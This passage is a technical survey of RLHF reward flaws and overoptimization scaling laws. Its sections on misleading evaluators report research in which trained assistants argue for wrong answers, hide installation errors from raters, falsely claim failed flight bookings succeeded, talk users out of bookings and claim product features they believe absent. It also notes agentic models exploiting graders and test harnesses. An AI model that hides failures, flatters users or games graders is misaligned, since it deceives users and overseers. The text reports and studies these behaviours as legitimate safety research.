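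Chandna and colleagues then corrected the setup for the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, and replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 as the policy so that it could handle the longer text. They also had the policy write its reasoning before its answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Reward and accuracy now rose together, with accuracy going from 49% to 72% (their appendix gives 36% to 70%). With the original setup, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

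This is strong evidence that a reward model trained on human preferences can improve accuracy on the same task when it has the relevant information, but weaker evidence about persuasion. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether people would find the corrected policy's remaining errors easier or harder to catch.

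Those errors might be just as persuasive and still do less damage if there were fewer of them. Suppose, combining figures from the two studies, that evaluators accept 46.7% of a policy's errors before training and 70.2% afterward, while its accuracy rises from 49% to 72%. The share of all answers that are wrong but accepted would fall from 24% to 20%, so people would be deceived less often even though they would be less likely to notice any given mistake.

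In a further experiment, the researchers kept the newer policy and the new instructions but went back to the shortened stories and again hid the story from the reward model. Accuracy barely rose above chance, which shows how much the missing text mattered. Yet the pattern they had set out to explain, in which reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return. The change of model or instructions was enough to remove it, so the critique's claim that the reward hacking was "entirely due" to the missing text is too strong.

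That pattern was never central to the human results. Accuracy in the original setup fell by only about two points, on a task where guessing gives 50%. People were misled because accuracy stayed near chance while the arguments became more convincing. This can happen without any fall in accuracy, so ruling it out in the new experiment would require asking people to judge the answers.

### The reply, and what survives

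The original team told Chandna and colleagues that the flaws in the reward were intrinsic to the design. In a written reply to an earlier version of the critique, the team called the experiment a "model organism", meaning a system built with a known flaw to study its effects. They had given the policy no instructions or examples that encouraged deception, and had not rewarded deception as such. They argued that an exploitable reward doesn't make the resulting behavior intentional, because the reward models' flaws differed from those of the people later misled.

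The team also defended the experiment's realism, arguing that many developers can't afford to train on long texts and that widely used training software commonly shortens them. The team hid the story from the reward model to represent a person with no time to check a long article, and earlier experiments had withheld the text from human judges too. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

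The reply's point about intention is reasonable, since a badly designed reward can teach a behavior that nobody wanted. Its point about realism is less convincing. The original paper presented its method as a standard RLHF pipeline, but a developer who found most training questions unanswerable would normally fix them. The reward model also had no way to check anything, whereas real raters who lack time can at least look up one suspicious quotation.

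The finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular policies still stands, and Chandna and colleagues did not dispute it. Arguments that scored well with a reward model that lacked the passage also persuaded people who had it. If the control used the same shortened stories, as seems likely, then missing information alone did not make the policy so persuasive, and the reward must have contributed.

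The programming result has fewer problems. The experiment's code truncated 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. But most descriptions were complete, and the reward used only two easy tests regardless of these limits. In the earlier version, the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect. However, the programming reward was a fixed rule rather than a reward model trained on human judgments, so this setting shows what happens when a policy learns to satisfy an imitation of a hurried rater.

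The study shows that RLHF can make a model better at defending wrong answers when the right one is hard to find and the evidence can't be checked when the reward is assigned. It doesn't show how often this happens in a well-built system, and its increases of 18 to 24 percentage points are poor estimates of the effect in one. Chandna and colleagues accept that the risk is plausible, but they doubt how far it arises with hired raters. They note that training on users' feedback has already misled people in deployed products. The GPT-4o update is the best-known case of such training going wrong.

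### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters often lack information relevant to what they are judging, and a reward model that can't see the story is an extreme case. A coding assistant, for example, may run hundreds of commands before it reports back, and few raters will inspect them all. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF learns when raters see only part of what happened.

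The analysis assumes that a rater cares about what happened but has to infer it from a log. The rater considers the events that could have produced the log, weighs each by how likely it seems, and judges the log by the weighted average of their values. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF finds the behavior with the highest apparent value, which may not have the highest true value.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs a graphics driver and then a software package called CUDA. Installing the driver adds 1 point. Trying to install CUDA adds another 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The assistant can also add a short instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If CUDA then fails, the rater doesn't see the failure, but would deduct another point for hiding it if they found out.

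Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When the log shows only the driver, the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure, for a total reward of −5, or never tried to install CUDA, for a total of 1. The rater therefore scores the log at the average, −2. A visible failure scores −4, so the assistant gets a higher score by hiding the failure.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Apparent average value |
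|---|---|---|
| Installs the driver and stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

The best behavior is to try the installation and leave any errors visible, but RLHF will train the policy to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy makes raters overestimate what it achieved. The term does not imply that the policy intends to deceive anyone.

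A suspicious enough rater would remove this advantage. If the rater gives probability s to a hidden failure, a log that mentions only the driver appears to be worth 1 − 6s. The visible failure is worth −4, so hiding errors gets the higher rating in this example unless s is at least 5/6, or about 83%.

But suspicion also causes problems. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing. The assistant should then install only the driver, which has a true value of 1. A rater who is 90% sure that a log that doesn't mention CUDA hides a failure will value this one at −4.4. A visible attempt at CUDA has an average value of −2.5, which looks better, so RLHF will teach the assistant to make an attempt that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which a policy gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. Long, detailed logs that nobody wants to read are another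 example.

They prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong in this model. For any policy,

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

If the policy RLHF selects does not have the highest true value, and the best policy does not have the highest apparent value, then the selected policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best one. The left side of the equation, apparent value minus true value, is therefore larger for the selected policy. The right side must be larger too, so raters overestimate the selected policy more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both. The result also extends to direct preference optimization.

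The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that raters judge consistently by their beliefs. It also assumes that raters don't know exactly which policy they are judging. A perfectly rational rater who did know could work out the policy's average value without reading any logs, and the gap would vanish. Real raters fall between knowing nothing about the policy and knowing it exactly, since they may learn over time that a certain model tends to hide its errors.

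More comparisons would not solve the problem. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best behavior. When Lang and colleagues built the rater's beliefs into the learning process, it succeeded in three. In the fourth, the rater's choices were not enough to determine the best behavior. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so comparing logs cannot show how the rater would value these two outcomes separately.

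### Simulated users who cannot see the error

Williams and Carroll built a similar situation into one of their experiments. A user asks an assistant to book a flight, for instance, and the assistant's booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Another language model plays the user and tends to give a thumbs-down when the assistant admits that the booking failed.

The assistant was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had already had safety training and behaved well at first. After a few rounds of training on these ratings, it claimed that the booking had succeeded, carried on as if it had never tried, or discouraged the user from booking at all. In one example, it asked whether the user was sure about going to New York in this weather. All three responses hide the failure, and they work because the rating comes before the user can discover it.

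The researchers then used another model to remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of them more often, which the filter was worse at recognizing. A safeguard that catches only obvious deception can leave subtler deception as the best way to earn reward. Adding ordinary safety data, even as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior the researchers tested. It did improve the models' scores on standard tests, which could falsely reassure a developer.

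The models' written reasoning was also an unreliable safeguard. In a simulated therapy setting, where some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits, the researchers let a trained model reason privately before it replied. In that reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the facts of the case. Training had never rewarded this reasoning directly. Williams and Carroll caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer.

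The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and they think hired raters would be harder to exploit than users. A model usually knows nothing about the hired rater, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters in general. But hired raters can't see hidden tool errors either, unless developers show them the full record or provide AI critics to help them inspect it.

### When the model has the right information

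In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the policy usually lacked the information it needed, so its false arguments may have begun as guesses. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that did have the information. Its title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

The researchers simulated a shop where the user can see only the prices of three products and asks an assistant for one with a particular feature. They varied the assistant's data on the cheapest product, which listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or didn't specify. Another language model then classified what the assistant told the user. The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

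| Product data | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The trained assistant was slightly more accurate when the news was good, and far less accurate when it was bad or missing. The last row matters most to the dispute over Wen and colleagues' experiment. The assistant had the correct answer in its data and still usually gave the wrong one, so a lack of information can't explain the errors. The user couldn't check the claim, so the reward could favor good news whether or not it was true, as Lang and colleagues' theory would predict.

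Liang and colleagues also wanted to know whether RLHF had confused the model about the facts or had only changed what it said. They asked it about each feature again as a multiple-choice question and used the probability it gave to "true" as an estimate of its internal belief, p. They then compared these probabilities with its claims to the user, y, where 1 means that it claimed the feature and 0 that it denied it. Their Bullshit Index is

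index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to half of a set of statements and 0.1 to the other half. If it asserts only the first half, its claims match its beliefs perfectly and the index is 0. If it also asserts half of the statements it considers unlikely, the correlation drops to 0.58 and the index rises to 0.42. An index near 1 means that claims and beliefs are almost unrelated. A model that always asserted the opposite of what it believed would also have an index of 0, because its claims would still depend entirely on its beliefs, but its correlation would be negative, while an honest model's would be positive.

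After RLHF, the models claimed much more often that products had particular features, especially features they had rated as unlikely. The association between the product data and the models' claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth, though not much more confused about it.

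That conclusion depends on treating a multiple-choice answer as a belief. The format of a question can change a model's answer, and RLHF may have affected conversation more than multiple-choice questions simply because it trained the model on conversation. Comparing the assistant's claims directly with the product data avoids this problem and shows the same loss of accuracy. But this comparison doesn't measure whether shoppers who were looking for errors would have believed the claims. Wen and colleagues did measure whether their evaluators, who were looking for errors, believed the model's answers.

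## How does quality change as optimization increases?

The harm a flawed reward does depends on how hard a developer optimizes it. Light optimization improved OpenAI's Reddit summaries, but heavy optimization turned them into gibberish, so quality must have peaked somewhere in between. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall and found two short formulas that describe it well.

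### A reward model in place of people

Drawing such a curve from human ratings would be very expensive. Neighboring policies differ only slightly, so each point requires many comparisons, and each reward model requires many points. Gao and colleagues instead replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth.

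The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model and scored its answers with both that model (the proxy) and the gold model. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and measured gold scores in standard deviations.

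This design measures only reward model error. The gold model is both the rater and the standard of quality, so rating error is zero by construction, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. In one of their examples, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 30,000, the proxy scored a muddled sentence about potholes highest, and its gold score was 0.55. Most people would say the second answer is worse, but it counts as an improvement here because its gold score is higher.

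In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert describes a version of the experiment that Anthropic ran with real human preferences. Its researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized a policy against one model and scored the policy with both. This reveals errors that only one model makes. But if the raters shared a preference for long answers, both models would learn it, and comparing their scores would not expose it.

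### Two formulas

Both of Gao and colleagues' formulas measure optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. If R is the gain in gold reward, then

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The researchers estimated both from the data for each method and reward model. (This β has nothing to do with the KL penalty coefficient.)

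R peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so R peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's distance and four times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so R peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β · exp(α/β − 1). The gain falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is about 2.7 times the peak's distance and 7.4 times its KL divergence.

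For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table shows the curve for the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.53 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

In this example, sampling 16 answers per prompt already brings 90% of the possible gain, and it would take 24 million answers per prompt to lose all of it. Under best-of-n, increasing n past its best value reduces the gain slowly because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

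Reinforcement learning can over-optimize much more easily. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. Suppose α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, which are again invented values. The gain peaks at 0.90 when d is about 4.5 (20 nats) and falls to zero when d is about 12 (148 nats). If the peak comes after 1,000 steps, about 1,700 more would undo all the improvement.

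Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it accurately predicted the new results when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support because they didn't test it on unseen results in this way. It also can't be right at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite, but the finite-slope alternatives they tried extrapolated worse.

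Both formulas describe averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can be quite different. In the riddle example, the gold score fell from 0.48 for the sponge answer to −0.34 at n = 100, where the proxy scored an answer about a tornado highest. The gold score rose again at larger n.

Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning also uses about ten times as much KL divergence as the other method. A policy can change its wording in ways that add to the divergence but affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL limit that suits one method is therefore a poor guide for the other.

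### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues left the usual KL penalty out of most of their experiments, then compared runs with penalties of different strengths. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the policy's proxy reward but not its gold reward. A stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, which ending training sooner would also have done.

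If this holds generally, a penalty can keep a policy from going past the peak but can't raise the peak. The researchers warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

Early stopping is also a standard remedy for overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. A developer can detect overfitting by testing the model on examples it has not seen. Lambert points out that this doesn't work for overoptimization, because the policy gets better at earning the proxy reward even on new prompts. A developer needs a measure of quality other than the proxy reward to find where quality peaks.

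The reinforcement learning formula also suggests how much a developer could gain by collecting new comparisons during training. Suppose a run covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The new comparisons add βd log k to the predicted gain. With the invented values above, using four rounds instead of one would raise the gain at d = 4.5 from 0.90 to about 2.1. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short.

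### Why the score overstates the gain

Part of the gap between proxy and gold reward comes from simple noise. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. The expected quality of an answer with score s is then

s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and the reward model's error have equal variance, the best-scoring answer's quality is on average half its score. For example, if both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 147 answers has an average score of 3.7 and an average quality of 1.9. With a perfect reward model, the average quality would be 2.6.

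Noise of this kind wastes some of the optimization, but expected quality still rises whenever the score rises. Such noise can explain why the gold reward lags behind the proxy reward, but not why the gold reward eventually falls.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain why the initial rise follows the square root of the KL divergence. They assume that the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For a policy that has moved K nats from its starting point, a standard inequality then gives, for any positive number t,

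gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The gain therefore can't grow faster than d, however accurate the reward model is. At 4 nats the limit is 2.8 standard deviations. A perfect choice among 147 answers uses 4 nats and gains 2.6 standard deviations.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimizing a measure can go wrong, and Gao and colleagues use these categories to interpret the curves. One of the four, regressional Goodhart, is selecting for noise. In both formulas, it makes α smaller than the rate at which the proxy reward rises.

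Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization leads a policy to produce outputs for which the proxy no longer tracks quality. For instance, longer answers may be better only within the range of lengths in the reward model's training data, and the policy may go far beyond that range. Gao and colleagues expect this effect to be the main cause of the fall in gold reward, and so of β, but they did not test that explanation separately.

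In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, as when informative answers happen to be long. Its effect on the curves would look much like that of noise.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. The GPT-3 models in these experiments were too weak to do that, and Gao and colleagues caution that their formulas may not hold for models that can. Lambert reports that models trained on coding and other agentic tasks now exploit graders, test harnesses and tools instead of solving the task, which is much closer to adversarial Goodhart.

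### Rare but enormous errors

Quality may fall because a few answers have extremely large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty may then give no protection. Their result concerns heavy-tailed errors, for which the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Many quantities are heavy-tailed, including financial returns.

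Suppose answer scores have a heavy-tailed distribution in which the probability of scoring above x is 1/x³. About one answer in a billion then scores above 1,000. If a policy gave such answers one time in a thousand and otherwise behaved as before, its average score would rise by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats. If it instead gave answers that score above a million one time in a million, the average would rise by the same amount, with a KL divergence of about 0.00003 nats. If the distribution were exponential, with a probability of exp(−x) of scoring above x, a similar strategy would produce a KL divergence of about 1 nat however high the score threshold.

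Almost all of the policy's answers are unchanged, and the few new ones score well only because the reward model overrates them, so users gain nothing. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. But they also proved that weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit.

They then looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. The scores of random text and of ordinary model answers mostly looked close to normal, although one set of results was ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for text with extreme scores. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. They could not search all possible text, so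 these models may still have heavy tails.

### When errors depend on quality

If reward models have light tails and their errors are unrelated to quality, Gao and colleagues' curves should not have turned downward. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors were probably related to quality. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors while the public ones did not.

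They give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of quality and optimization still fails. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Scores are exact, except for middling answers with a quality between −1 and 1, whose scores have an error with a standard deviation of 2. Answers that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, but those that score above 3 have an average of only 0.34. Very few answers are good enough to deserve a 3, so most of those that get one are middling answers with a lucky error. (Kwa and colleagues write that the average goes to zero as the score rises further. It actually goes to 1, but quality still stalls there.)

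*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out when this happens for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose that scores are normally distributed in both groups, with averages μ_c for correct answers and μ_w for wrong ones, and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

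n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

This approximates where the decline begins, not the exact best value of n. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, n ≈ 7. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, n ≈ 3,000. A fairly small difference in how consistently a reward model scores wrong answers can therefore determine whether a developer ever sees a decline.

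Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, derive what best-of-n approaches as n grows without limit, assuming that quality has a maximum.

| Errors in the score | Average quality of the chosen answer for very large n |
|---|---|
| Normal, unrelated to quality | The maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails), unrelated to quality | A plateau between the starting average and the maximum |
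| Heavy-tailed, unrelated to quality | The starting average |
| Normal, with the widest spread among bad answers | Below the starting average |

In this analysis, heavy tails alone can at most return quality to its starting level. Gao and colleagues' formulas fall below zero if extrapolated far enough. A policy that ends up worse than it started suggests that the errors depend on quality.

When n is large, only the reward model's errors near the top of its ranking matter. With 64 answers per prompt, the chosen answer is in the top 1% of the starting policy's answers by score about half the time. A reward model can rank most answers correctly, and so do well on a standard accuracy test, but still be badly wrong about the few that best-of-n selects. Gui and colleagues prove that average quality can fall as n increases only if, somewhere in the ranking, answers with higher scores are worse on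 average.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion for training with a KL penalty. Suppose a reward model ranks the worse half of a policy's answers correctly but the better half in reverse order. By the paper's formula, as the penalty weakens, the trained policy's win rate against the starting policy rises from 50% to about 63% and then falls back to 50%, because the answer the reward model scores highest is only average. A reward model that ranks only the best 10% correctly and reverses all the others leads to nearly the best possible policy under strong optimization.

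### Methods without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found much the same rise and fall in quality with direct preference optimization (DPO), even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven penalty strengths for each method and used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset.

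The win rate first rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. With weak penalties, most policies did best after training on only a quarter of the comparisons and got worse over the rest. The decline began before training repeated any comparison, so repetition can't explain it. IPO was less prone to the problem than the other two methods.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a peak followed by a decline, but not one particular equation. The gold standard also differed from Gao and colleagues', because GPT-4 had not supplied the preferences used for training. A fall in the win rate could therefore reflect errors in the human comparisons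 and GPT-4's own biases, as well as errors in learning from those comparisons.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. A dataset covers a tiny share of all possible answers, and the DPO objective depends only on how the probabilities of the compared answers have changed relative to one another. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data compare A with B twice, with each winning once. The objective is minimized whenever A and B are equally likely. A policy can meet that condition by giving each of them half the time, but it can also meet it while almost always giving C, which nobody has judged.

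This happened in a small simulation with a single comparison. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data, while both compared sequences became less likely. In ordinary RLHF, a reward model would have scored those new sequences during training, even if badly.

Rafailov and colleagues added a correction to the DPO objective to discourage long summaries, but the win rate still rose and then fell. Training was evidently exploiting other features besides length.

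### Newer tests of the curve

Training on rubrics can produce the same pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a run on medical questions in which the proxy reward and a separate gold score rose together until about step 240. The gold score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the policy was worse than it had been at step 240. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

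With best-of-n sampling, quality can rise and then fall, but it can also improve steadily or decline from the start. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall "an inevitable property" of best-of-n and similar methods, though *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the same research also describes the other outcomes. For example, a reward model that scores every answer 5 points too high still ranks them perfectly, so best-of-n will never make the answers worse.

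Gui and colleagues tested how often quality falls, using 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, including mathematics and science questions. They used each reward model to choose among up to 32 answers per prompt. Unlike Gao and colleagues' gold scores, correctness is independent of the reward models. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was no worse than average. The other six were all in programming. With one of those reward models, correctness was highest at n = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, correctness fell as soon as there was more than one answer to choose from, with losses of 8 to 17 points.

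They also tested four reward models with up to 256 answers to mathematics problems and found no statistically clear decline in quality when the reward models saw both the question and the answer. Overoptimization is therefore far from universal when developers choose among a moderate number of answers. But choosing among 256 answers amounts to only about 4.5 nats of optimization, and quality that is still rising at that point may fall later. In one of their simulations, quality kept rising up to n = 512 even though heavy-tailed errors guaranteed an eventual decline.

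Weaker regularization sometimes helps. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with a form of DPO that collects new comparisons throughout training. The comparisons came from generative reward models, which are language models that write out their verdicts. A larger model of the same family, trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes, served as the gold standard and gave each policy a chess-style rating.

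In one run, the gold rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501 by the end. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge never reached as high a rating but finished ahead at 542, so which judge looked better depended on when training stopped. In another experiment, which varied the strength of the penalty, the peak rating rose from 357 with the strongest penalty to 1,122 with the weakest. Within the range tested, stronger penalties mostly held back real improvement, at least by the gold model's standard.

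The gold model is itself an imperfect standard. In one of the successful runs, 94% of the stories from the best-rated version of the policy began with the same line. The gold model compared stories two at a time, so it could not penalize repetition across prompts, and each story may have looked good in its own comparison. When the researchers had a different language model compare a sample of the stories, its judgments did not clearly confirm the gold model's preferences.

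## Do larger reward models and more feedback narrow the gap?

To reduce reward model error, a developer can train a larger reward model or collect more comparisons. Gao and colleagues tried both in the experiments behind their two formulas, using a large reward model in place of human raters. Both changes reduced overoptimization, but they could not affect rating error because the labels were correct by definition.

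### Larger reward models

The researchers varied the reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and kept the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons the same. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, by similar amounts for each tenfold increase in size. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every reward model, and β fell as the models grew. With a larger reward model, the policy therefore improved for longer, but no faster at the start.

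A small change in β can greatly change the peak gain. In the earlier example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, lowering β to 0.15 would raise the peak gain from 0.90 to 1.55 and move the peak from 20 nats to 106. Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in β as a gain in robustness, meaning that larger reward models make fewer serious mistakes on answers unlike those in their training data.

### More comparisons

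More data also led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but only above a minimum of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size predicted the labels little better than chance, and optimizing against them raised gold scores very little. Above it, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not need much less data to reach the threshold, although Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

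The small datasets failed because they gave the reward model too little information, not too few training steps. Training on the same comparisons four times over did not change the gold score, while training once on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

Reward model size and the amount of feedback may be partly interchangeable. Reward models that predicted held-out labels equally well tended to be about equally robust to best-of-n optimization, whether their accuracy came from more parameters or more comparisons. Gao and colleagues call the evidence for this weak.

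### What a comparison is worth

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, but Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. In their formula, the achievable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

The part involving K is the limit of σ√(2K), which applies even to a perfect reward model. The part involving M comes from how few answers the comparisons cover. Imagine a large stock of possible answers whose qualities are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of them relevant. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.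 The policy can at best find the highest-quality answer among the 2pM, and the best of N such answers exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N). Together, the two limits give

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where the added 1 covers prompts for which no compared answer is relevant.

A developer could in principle get close to this limit. With M comparisons, a developer can compare every pair among about √(2M) answers and so rank them completely. For example, 10,000 comparisons are enough to rank 141 answers. Choosing the best relevant answer from that ranking gains roughly σ√(2 log(p√(2M))). Since log √M is half of log M, this gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit when M is large. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain grows at the same rate when the labels are noisy, provided there are enough of them.

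The logarithm means that extra data quickly loses value. Suppose that every compared answer is relevant (p = 1) and that K is large enough not to matter. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 multiplies the gain by

√(log 1,000,000 / log 10,000) = √1.5 ≈ 1.22

so a hundred times as much data buys about 22% more improvement. Doubling the gain would take 10¹⁶ comparisons. If only 1% of the compared answers are relevant to a typical prompt, the same hundredfold increase is worth about 41%, because 10,000 comparisons then reveal much less to begin with.

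The formula also suggests optimizing until K is close to log(pM), which for p = 1 is 9.2 nats with 10,000 comparisons and 13.8 nats with 1,000,000. A smaller K keeps the policy from using all the information in the comparisons, while a larger one brings no further gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. These figures don't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, which uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

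### Testing the formula

To test the effect of M, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, had a language model write 600 answers to each, and paired the answers to make 300 comparisons per prompt. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

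For the smallest proxy, the proposed formula, based on √(log M), explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, a statistically indistinguishable fit, while curves based on √M and M explained only 80.3% and 57.1%. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M when the labels had no noise. The two curves are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over that range √(log M) is nearly linear in log M. Under either curve, each tenfold increase in data raises the peak by a roughly constant or slowly shrinking amount.

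The 22% figure comes from the formula, not from these measurements. The fitted curves include a free constant, so they support the shape of the growth but not its exact proportions. The experiments also used no human labels. Instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning, the researchers reweighted sampled answers to approximate the policy that would maximize the penalized objective. The theory assumes that quality is normally distributed, but the gold scores for the four prompts they examined were somewhat skewed.

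### Noise and shared bias

In another version of the experiment, Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. The peak gold score still rose with the number of comparisons in much the same way. Random mistakes favor good and bad answers alike, so they tend to cancel as comparisons accumulate, but mistakes that most raters share do not.

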